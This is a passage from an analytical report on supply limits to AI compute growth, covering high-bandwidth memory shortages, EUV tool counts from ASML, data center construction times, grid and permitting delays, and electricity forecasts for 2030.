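Packaging now looks like a smaller problem than chipmaking. Joining finished chips together is much simpler than making them, so packaging firms can add capacity faster than a chipmaker can build a fab. Dylan Patel lists packaging, power and data centers as bottlenecks with fairly short lead times, and he expects the main limit to move back to the chips. Forecasters who treated the packaging shortage as a lasting limit would have been wrong, which is a reason for some caution about assuming the next limit will last.

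Memory is harder. High-bandwidth memory consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked on top of one another, with a very wide connection to the processor. A stack of the kind Rubin uses sends 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second, so it delivers

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6 trillion bytes a second.

Ordinary memory taking up the same length of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 billion bytes a second, 20 to 40 times less than stacked memory. AI chips could use ordinary memory, but the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Stacked memory holds a quarter to a third as many bits per unit of wafer area, so each gigabyte for an AI chip uses as much wafer as three or four gigabytes for a phone.

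Memory makers were slow to respond to the demand from AI. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. AI models that work with long texts need a lot of memory, but this demand took about a year to affect prices, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A fab takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending.

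Until those fabs open, much of AI's extra memory has to come from supply that would otherwise go into consumer devices. The price of phone memory has tripled, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone's 12 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis projected that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, with the steepest cuts in cheap models. Consumer devices still used more than half of all memory when Patel spoke, so memory has more capacity left to shift than TSMC's 3-nanometer lines do, but that capacity can be shifted only once. If consumer devices used half of all memory wafers and then cut their use in half, other buyers would have 1.5x as many wafers, enough for about eight months of growth at 1.8x a year.

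The memory makers are now investing heavily. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML expects its sales of new systems for making memory to grow more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for systems for making advanced processors. ASML's customers plan several very large memory fabs, which will open in phases over the coming years. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are expanding, as is TSMC.

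High prices brought investment, but too late to prevent a shortage. In April 2026, ASML (2026) reported that memory makers said they had sold out for the year and expected supply problems to continue past 2026. In the transcript *ASML Holding NV*, chief executive Christophe Fouquet says chipmakers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

### How many chips the EUV tools allow

Dylan Patel argues that a shortage of fab buildings limits chip output in 2026 and 2027, and that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the number of EUV tools. His calculation starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

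- about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process
- about 6,000 wafers on the 5-nanometer process
- about 170,000 wafers of memory.

To print one layer of a chip, a machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through this about 70 times, and about 20 of those exposures need an EUV tool. The 3-nanometer wafers therefore need

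55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures.

Patel puts the total at about 2 million exposures. Because so few wafers are 5-nanometer, nearly all of the other 900,000 must be for memory, or about five per memory wafer.

He assumes that an EUV tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds up to 3.5 tools per gigawatt.

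Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools before 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. If every tool worked only on AI chips, they could supply

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

The true figure for 2030 would be somewhat lower, because ASML ships its tools in pieces, and reassembling and testing them takes many months. Excluding the last hundred tools lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

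Two hundred gigawatts is far more than companies are adding now. Patel puts additions in the United States in 2026 at about 20 gigawatts. A rough worldwide figure can be worked out from Epoch AI's chip data. If sales stay on trend, companies will add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is the computing power of about 13 million GB200s. At 2,090 watts each, including servers, these would need about 28 gigawatts, or roughly 30 with cooling. Growing from 30 to 200 gigawatts in four years means growth of

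(200 ÷ 30)^(1/4) ≈ 1.6x a year.

Starting from Patel's American figure instead would give almost 1.8x, but that leaves out the rest of the world.

The number of tools grows only about 20% a year in this forecast, so most of the growth has to come from AI using a larger share of them. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts of AI chips takes about 105 tools, or roughly a third of those in use in 2026. The real share is probably lower, because many chips sold in 2026 are older models that need fewer exposures. Reaching 200 gigawatts would take 700 tools, so the number in use would have to slightly more than double and AI's share of their time would have to triple to about 100%. After that, if ASML kept adding 100 tools a year, output could grow only about 15% a year, plus any gains from making the tools faster.

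The same calculation can support both sides. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add about 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, and Patel considers that quite feasible because it would take only a quarter of the ceiling. But Anthropic and Google probably want similar amounts, and Elon Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year in space. There would not be enough EUV tools to make chips for all of them as well as for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

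### Why ASML and Zeiss expand slowly

An EUV tool costs $300 million to $400 million and is probably the most complicated machine that anyone makes in quantity. To produce the light, it drops beads of molten tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The light then bounces off a series of mirrors made by the German company Zeiss, each coated with many extremely thin, nearly perfect layers. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, and each new layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometers.

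Each tool needs about 18 of these mirrors, so 65 tools a year require about 1,200, and 110 would require about 2,000. These volumes are small enough that Zeiss works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on the mirrors. They are all highly specialized, and new staff would take a long time to train. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, and a shortage at any of the important ones can delay the tool.

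Suppliers also plan for less demand than their customers expect. In Patel's telling, the AI labs know how much computing power they need, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and some companies further up the chain plan for only half. They have been through several booms and busts, and few of them believe forecasts of 200 gigawatts a year. Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose labs want 100 gigawatts of chips, and Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 20% less than their customer asks for. Zeiss would then make enough mirrors for only

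100 × 0.8^4 ≈ 41 gigawatts.

Having so few suppliers hurts most here, because there is no more optimistic competitor to build the missing capacity. ASML is the only company selling EUV tools, and Patel expects Chinese firms to have working ones by 2030 but not to make many. New chipmakers would not solve the problem either. Musk plans a fab that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab, and Patel thinks he could put up the building in a year or two. But Musk would still have to develop a manufacturing process, which is much harder, and buy EUV tools from ASML.

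### Larger orders

EUV tools cost little compared with the data centers that depend on them. Dylan Patel estimates that the 3.5 tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the tools would add only about 2% to the cost of that gigawatt, and much less if the increase were spread over the years a tool lasts. Patel suggests that someone could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten tools two years later, although he doubts ASML would accept.

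Firm orders several years ahead are probably more useful to ASML than higher prices, because they reduce the risk of building too much. ASML could charge more. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that demand gave it more flexibility on prices, and *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans increases despite resistance from TSMC. But ASML is not short of money. In the second quarter of 2026 it had €1.3 billion of cash left after its expenses and investments, and spent about €1.1 billion buying back its own shares.

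Those orders are now arriving, and ASML has raised its plans several times. In April it expected to make at least 60 standard EUV tools in 2026 and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. That would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had expected ASML to make little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, so his forecast for the later years looks too low.

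ASML can reach those numbers in its existing buildings by using the space better. In July, Dassen described 85 tools as a good balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could deliver. Three months later, Fouquet said planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and that ASML was looking for ways to make more, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

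This suggests that EUV tools could become scarce about a year earlier than Patel expected. However, Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that interest in a future order is not a sale and that customers can still change their forecasts. Chipmakers that fear a shortage also have a reason to ask for more tools than they need.

The few suppliers therefore do respond when their customers commit early. But the number of tools ASML makes has so far grown about 1.3x a year, and new tools add only gradually to the hundreds already in use.

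### Faster tools

The number of tools understates ASML's expansion, because newer models are faster. Dassen said the tools planned for 2027, 30% more than in 2026, would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, so the average new tool would be about 12% faster. According to MarketBeat's summary, a coming model is rated at 260 wafers an hour, and speeds would reach about 330 by 2031 with a 1,000-watt light source, an improvement of roughly 6% a year after 2027.

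The next table shows how much these plans change the ceiling. It starts from 275 tools at the end of 2025 and keeps Patel's 3.5 tools per gigawatt. The last two columns show the average growth in gigawatts added per year from 2026 to 2030, starting from 30 gigawatts.

| ASML's output to 2030 | Tools at end of 2030 | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) | Growth if all tools serve AI | Growth if half serve AI |
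|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 | 1.61x | 1.35x |
| ASML's July plan, then 110 a year | 755 | 216 | 1.64x | 1.38x |
| 30% more tools every year | 863 | 247 | 1.69x | 1.42x |
| 30% more every year, and faster tools | equivalent to 990 | 283 | 1.75x | 1.47x |

None of these cases reaches the 1.8x a year that would keep physical output on trend, even if every EUV tool made only AI chips. ASML would produce far more capacity in the last row than in the first, but the growth the tools would allow is less than 0.15x a year higher, because so many of the tools in use in 2030 are already installed or planned.

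If chips do 1.3x as much work per watt each year as the year before, in line with the longer-run trend, the last column implies that compute sales could still grow 1.8x to 1.9x a year. If AI took every EUV tool, sales could grow 2.1x to 2.3x a year. These are four-year averages. AI's share of the tools can rise quickly at first, so growth could stay near 2.5x for a year or two and then fall well below the average.

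The weakest input is Patel's average of 75 wafers an hour, less than a third of the 260 that ASML's coming model is rated for. The real average is certainly lower than 260, because rated speeds usually assume less light per exposure than many advanced layers need, and many installed tools are old. But it could well be higher than 75. An average of 100 would raise Patel's ceiling to about 270 gigawatts and the growth rate in the table's first row to 1.7x.

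Chipmakers can also upgrade tools they already own instead of waiting for new ones. ASML expects its service and upgrade sales to grow more than 30% in 2026, and they reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter, according to Nordqvist. The table omits these upgrades, so it is slightly pessimistic. However, more advanced chips may need more EUV exposures per wafer, which would offset some of the gain.

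A change in memory design could help more. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically inside a single chip, which would produce many more bits from each EUV exposure. Dylan Patel thinks this is very likely, but not until the end of the decade or early in the next one. Memory makers would also have to replace many of the other tools in their fabs.

### Older factories

If EUV tools run short, chipmakers could go back to older processes. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips on 7-nanometer lines, which Chinese firms already do with older lithography tools. He noted that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while a Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also use in a new 7-nanometer chip. ASML is expanding output of the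 older tools as quickly as that of EUV tools, from about 130 in 2026 to perhaps 220 in 2028.

Dylan Patel replied that peak speed makes old chips look better than they are. Large AI models run on many chips at once (DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 160 for one of its models), and data moves about ten times more slowly between chips than within one. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to move between chips. He says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper when running certain models at 100 tokens a second, even though its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

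That comparison partly supports the other side. Hopper and Blackwell use about the same manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain must have come mostly from better design and networking, and engineers could build some of those improvements into a 7-nanometer chip. Patel accepts that some would carry over, and he thinks buyers might turn to older processes if computing power became valuable enough.

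Older processors would still need modern memory. Memory accounts for at least 40% of the EUV exposures behind a gigawatt of Rubin chips, so moving all the processors to older lines would let the same EUV machines support at most about 2.5 times as many gigawatts. A data center with older processors would also need much more electricity to match one filled with Rubin chips.

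## Data centers, power and the case from modular hardware

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. Optimists expect data center construction to expand quickly because a data center is mostly copies of a few products. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $3.9 million and draws about 132 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of computing equipment is roughly 7,600 identical racks. Generators, chillers and batteries also come in standard units. Factories can make all of these in advance, and crews can install them in many halls at once. Unlike a data center, a refinery or a nuclear plant produces nothing until nearly every part is in place.

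Suppose a builder divides a one-gigawatt site into ten halls, each of which takes 12 months to build, and starts a new hall every month. The first hall opens in month 12, half the site is running by month 16, and the last hall opens in month 21. With twice as many crews, the builder could finish 20 halls in the same time. Doubling the workforce at a nuclear plant would not halve its construction time. But if all ten halls depend on one grid connection that takes five years, none can open on time without another source of power.

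Patel and Dean suggest that a company needing 50 gigawatts could buy a very large plot and build a factory there to make compute halls, complete with power and cooling. Nobody has done this yet. But ordinary prefabrication has become standard at American AI data centers in the past year, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

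### Whether small units spread faster

The main statistical evidence comes from energy technologies. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared products ranging from e-bikes to nuclear plants. They call technologies with small, cheap units granular and those with large, expensive units lumpy. For each technology, they plotted the cost or size of one unit against measures such as how long the technology took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market.

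Granular technologies spread faster, but unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in how long technologies took to spread. The link with learning was somewhat stronger, with unit size explaining 33% of the variation in how much costs fell with each doubling of installed capacity. Wilson and colleagues note that these comparisons leave out other influences, including how profitable each technology was.

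Their data on cost overruns in 350 electricity projects may be more relevant to data centers. A large AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars, which makes it as large a single investment as any project in the study, even though its racks are small, repeated units. Overruns tended to get worse as hydro, nuclear and thermal plants got larger, but tended to shrink as wind and solar plants got larger. The researchers attribute the wind and solar result to modular construction from standard units. A very large project can therefore carry less risk if builders assemble it from many identical parts.

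Cars were the clearest exception. They were fairly small and cheap, but they needed roads to be built first, and they took longer to spread than any other technology in the sample. Wilson and colleagues conclude that small units have an advantage only where the infrastructure is available, so their study supports the optimists' case for equipment more than for power.

Small units also wear out sooner, which can help a site that can't get more power, because its owner can replace old racks with more efficient ones. Swapping H100s for GB200s would give about 1.8 times as much computing capacity from the same electricity, although the denser racks need liquid cooling.

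### How long construction takes

The fastest well-known project is xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days, although xAI had heard estimates of two years. xAI fitted out an existing warehouse, so Colossus is weaker evidence for fast construction than it seems. The next table compares it with sites built from the ground up. The figures come from Knuhtsen and colleagues and from Epoch AI's essay on lead times, *What you need to know about AI data centers* and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

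| Site | Size | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 | about 150 megawatts of computing equipment | 122 days, in an existing building |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first building | 50 megawatts | 10 to 11 months (planned: 4) |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 1.2 gigawatts | about 2 years (planned) |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | 3.3 gigawatts | 18 months from first phase to last (forecast) |
| Meta, Hyperion | over 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years (forecast) |

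Epoch AI estimates that a typical large data center takes one to two years to build and a gigawatt-scale one takes one to three. Builders keep larger projects within that range by working on several buildings at once and opening them in phases. Abilene is about 24 times as large as the first Nebius building, but its planned construction time is only a little over twice as long.

The Nebius building is a useful test because its developer, DataOne, relied heavily on prefabricated parts. DataOne put up the shell remarkably fast, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, and installing and testing the cooling and electrical equipment took even longer. In mid-December 2025, satellite images showed about 25 megawatts running, compared with the 100 planned for the end of the year. Even so, 10 to 11 months is very fast by industry standards.

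*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from SynMax, which sells satellite tracking, followed 138 American projects due in 2025 with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts. The median time from first structure to opening was about five months shorter than in SynMax's older data. Large sites opened as quickly as smaller ones, but hyperscale campuses made up 94% of the sample, so there were few small sites for comparison.

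Meta had the quickest project. It cleared the land in late April 2025, had the first structures up eight weeks later, and installed chips in fabric tents before the permanent building was finished. Across its 11 projects, however, Meta was slower than the industry average.

These times are measured from the start of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a project can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, so the modular part of the work often takes less than half the total time.

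### What developers announced and what they built

Developers announce far more data centers than they build. They said that nearly 600 American projects totaling over 30 gigawatts would open in 2026, but in April SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts, likely to do so. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that the developer QTS had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

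The research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data center projects worldwide that were due in 2026 and would together need 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

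Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about the capacity that serious builders had planned. Many of the missing projects had no customer, financing or equipment on order. One 5-gigawatt "Data City" was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American data centers at the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented ones by less than 5%.

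Both sides could be right, because they count different things. Announcements are a poor guide to future capacity, and developers can miss announced targets without growth slowing down. Even better-run projects are sometimes late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite evidence that major projects, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, will be more than three months late, which the companies deny. By October, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to win approval for at least 47 large American projects.

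Delays in opening sites slow the growth of capacity only if they keep getting longer. If capacity is growing 1.8x a year and every site opens three months late, capacity is about 14% below plan at any given time but still grows 1.8x a year.

The growth of actual capacity is harder to establish. SynMax puts American additions at about 11 gigawatts in 2025, so its estimate for 2026 implies no growth in annual additions. Dylan Patel's estimate for 2026 is about 20 gigawatts. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency (IEA) fits the higher figure better. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, or grew at least 2.1x a year. SynMax's estimate is also hard to reconcile with chip sales, since companies are unlikely to keep doubling their spending on chips they cannot install.

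### Grid connections and equipment

Connecting a new data center to the grid can take 7 to 10 years in several American metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Speculative requests make the queues longer. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis believes 311 gigawatts of this is for data centers that nobody will build. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a connection study and asks developers to prove that they control the site, which has begun to slow speculative requests.

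Even modular, factory-made equipment can delay a data center if the factories are fully booked, because adding supply then requires building new ones. The tap-changer bushing, a small transformer part, now takes three to five years to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main equipment lines. Hitachi Energy announced a new American plant in September 2025 but does not expect to open it until 2028.

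Large buyers shorten these waits by ordering transformers before construction starts, paying deposits to reserve a place in the queue and buying from Chinese manufacturers. Smaller developers are less able to afford the deposits, so delays affect them more.

### Permits

Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, shows that a data center's planned generators can be easy to replace. The developers planned two on-site gas plants and applied for permits with emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

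The fuel cells still needed gas, and the only pipeline to the site had not been built. New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle swapped one kind of generator for another within months, but it had no substitute for the pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. 刘 (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice in September, warning that events beyond its control could disrupt the contract.

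### Skilled workers

The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site has a workforce of more than 5,000. Patel and Dean scale this up to get

5,000 ÷ 1.2 × 100 ≈ 417,000 workers for 100 gigawatts.

In the calculation, 417,000 workers would have 100 gigawatts under construction at once. If each site takes about two years, as Abilene does, they would complete roughly 50 gigawatts a year. Completing 100 gigawatts every year would take about 830,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

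Both figures are probably too high. Epoch AI reports about 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025, so the workforce was not at 5,000 throughout. Prefabrication also moves some skilled work into factories, and companies that had to pay inflated wages and provide housing in Abilene are now using more prefabrication elsewhere. At Abilene's peak staffing, adding 20 gigawatts a year would take about 170,000 people, or 2% of construction workers. That many people are available, but electricians and other specialists could be scarce in the small towns where many of the largest sites are.

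### Local consent

Local opposition can delay even a well-funded project. In New Mexico, organized opponents slowed every step of Oracle's plans, and state regulators cited about 7,155 comments when they ordered a public hearing. Developers have also withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues, who describe these cases, still judged most local opposition harmless to the companies' plans. At least 12 states had considered bills to freeze construction, and four Indiana counties had passed freezes, but none of those counties had data centers. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Developers who expect to lose a vote usually withdraw and try somewhere else.

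This is good evidence that opposition will not reduce capacity much in 2026 or 2027, since builders have already started on most of those sites. It is weaker evidence for 2029 or 2030, because developers need approvals for those sites now. Moving to remote areas may not be easy. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

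### Ways around the grid

Many developers are building their own gas-fired power plants. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a finding that a third of planned American data centers would generate power on site, mostly from gas. The Abilene data center is starting with on-site gas power and will connect to the grid later. 刘 reports that xAI has installed eight generators made from aircraft engines at a site in Mississippi.

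Few of these plants exist yet. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centers, but the IEA finds that only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

One reason is that a data center without a grid connection needs spare generators. The IEA estimates that it must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts over five years. If data centers bought every one of those turbines, they could run

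100 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 59 to 100 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 77 gigawatts,

or 12 to 15 gigawatts a year, and power companies would get none. Fuel cells and converted engines would add to this, as would any expansion by the turbine makers.

Solar panels and batteries are the most modular source of power. But Patel and Dean estimate that a one-gigawatt data center running on sunlight would need 4 to 7 gigawatts of panels to make up for nights and winters, plus many batteries. Panels that follow the sun would take about 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, while fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Most data centers will probably use batteries to smooth sudden swings in demand rather than to store solar power. These swings can exceed half of a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

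The cheapest option is to use less power when the grid is busiest. Power lines and plants have to be large enough for a few hours of peak demand and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. A Duke University study cited by Patel and Dean found that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their demand 0.25% of the time, or

0.0025 × 8,760 ≈ 22 hours a year.

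This would cost the data centers very little. At a rental price of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, losing 22 hours costs a one-gigawatt site about $25 million, while opening a month late costs it more than $800 million. The main drawback is that the spare capacity is spread across the country. One place often has enough for a 100-megawatt data center, but not for a site of several gigawatts. Smaller sites suit companies running models for customers better than companies that want one huge training cluster.

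### Electricity demand in 2030

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research center, both published new forecasts in 2026. The laboratory's forecasts are in the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

| Electricity used by data centers | Starting point | 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all data centers (IEA) | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | 1.14x |
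| World, AI-focused data centers (IEA) | | 3 times the 2025 level | 1.25x |
| United States, all data centers (Berkeley Lab) | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh (range: 521 to 843) | 1.22x |

Berkeley Lab's central estimate is that data centers will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives a range of 9% to 17%, 60% higher than EPRI's previous forecast.

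To convert energy into the size of grid connections, Smith and colleagues divide by the hours in a year and assume that data centers use half of the capacity they request:

649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.5 ≈ 148 gigawatts.

That would require about 17 gigawatts of new connections a year from 2024 to 2030. Data centers that use more of their connection capacity, or generate their own power, would need less.

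The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since Berkeley Lab's total for the United States would be two-thirds of the IEA's total for the world. Berkeley Lab estimates how much electricity the expected equipment would use but does not model whether the grid can supply it. The IEA accounts for shortages of power equipment and chips, which it says make faster growth before 2030 less likely.

Both forecasts assume that AI's physical growth slows sharply. Berkeley Lab relies on a market forecast in which annual shipments of AI chips rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 1.2x a year, although the chips also get larger. If electricity use by AI-focused data centers grows 1.25x a year, as the IEA forecasts, and computing capacity per watt improves by 1.3x to 1.4x a year, total computing capacity would grow roughly 1.6x to 1.75x a year.

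The IEA's forecast looks too low. If chip sales stay on trend, the chips sold in 2026 will need about 30 gigawatts. At an average of two-thirds of that power, they would use about 175 TWh a year, nearly two-fifths of the increase the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030. Some of the new chips will replace older ones, but not enough to bring growth down to the IEA's forecast. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers also grew 50% in 2025, twice the rate the IEA expects from now on.

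### Whether power or chips run short first

刘 writes that electricity has replaced chips as the main bottleneck in the United States, and Elon Musk has made the same claim. The article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and will lack a supply for 70 of them. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts.

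Worldwide, chips are probably still scarcer than power. TSMC has turned away orders, memory makers have sold out, and ASML's chief executive expects chip supply to fall short until at least 2028. Market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of processor dies is limiting sales of AI chips. Rising rents for old H100s also suggest a chip shortage. If power were the tighter limit, owners would have more reason to retire H100s and use the electricity for newer chips that do more work per watt.

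At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were not yet running. This is not strong evidence of a power shortage, because ordinary installation delays could explain most of the gap. The chips not yet running equaled about three to six months of sales at the time, and Epoch AI assumes that a data center needs about 150 days after its roof is finished to install and connect the equipment.

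Companies already choose building sites based on where they can get power, and power shortages delay some projects. Power could become the tighter limit within a few years. Suppose AI chips need 30 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, two-thirds of it in the United States, and this amount grows 1.35x to 1.61x a year (the range Dylan Patel's forecast for EUV tools allows). American data centers would then need 64 to 84 gigawatts of additional power in 2027 and 2028 combined, and 113 to 168 gigawatts from 2027 through 2029. The Duke study's 76 gigawatts and the IEA's 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas total about 91 to 103 gigawatts, which data centers would use up during 2029. After that, even the slower growth rate would require new power plants and transmission lines, and developers would have to start many of them before the end of 2026.

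## Forecasts for 2030 and how they have fared

Several researchers have made forecasts for 2030 based on the limits on money, chips and power, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Epoch AI has published detailed forecasts on both sides of the dispute. Their similar definitions and data make them easy to compare, but also less independent of one another than they look.

### Forecasts of continued growth

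In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow in 2030. For chips and for power spread over several sites, it projected total supply from companies' plans and assumed that one developer could obtain 10% to 40% of it. It then calculated how much training that share could support in two to nine months.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
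|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits the size of training runs because a model processes its data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer. Larger batches help only up to a point, so some runs are too large to finish in time however many chips a lab has.

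Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first and chips second. To estimate the power needed, it started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but chips would be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and the run would last 3 times as long:

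27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts,

or roughly 6. That would just fit. Epoch AI expected American data centers to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030 and thought the largest company could put about a quarter of that into one run. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, however, the same run would need about 17 gigawatts.

A year later, Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extends current trends unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. It forecasts that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year, so the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. The clusters that train them would cost around $200 billion each. Epoch AI argues that labs could justify that expense because their revenue had been tripling every year.

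It also forecasts that the world's installed AI compute will grow only 2.3x a year. Training runs can outgrow the total because a leading run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. But that room would not last much beyond 2030. If runs grew 4.5x a year without getting longer, the share needed after five years would be

2.5% × (4.5 ÷ 2.3)^5 ≈ 72%.

With EPRI, Epoch AI also forecast the electricity that the largest single run will draw. More compute requires more power, while better chips and longer runs reduce it, so

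growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length).

If compute grows 4.5x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.15x, power grows about 2.8x a year. The power used by leading runs had been growing 2.2x a year. Epoch AI assumed growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which would raise the power used by the largest run from just over 100 megawatts in 2025 to between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030. It also thought AI capacity worldwide could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts by then. Epoch AI did not examine in detail whether suppliers could provide this much power, so the upper end of its forecast mostly reflects what labs would want.

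### Lead times

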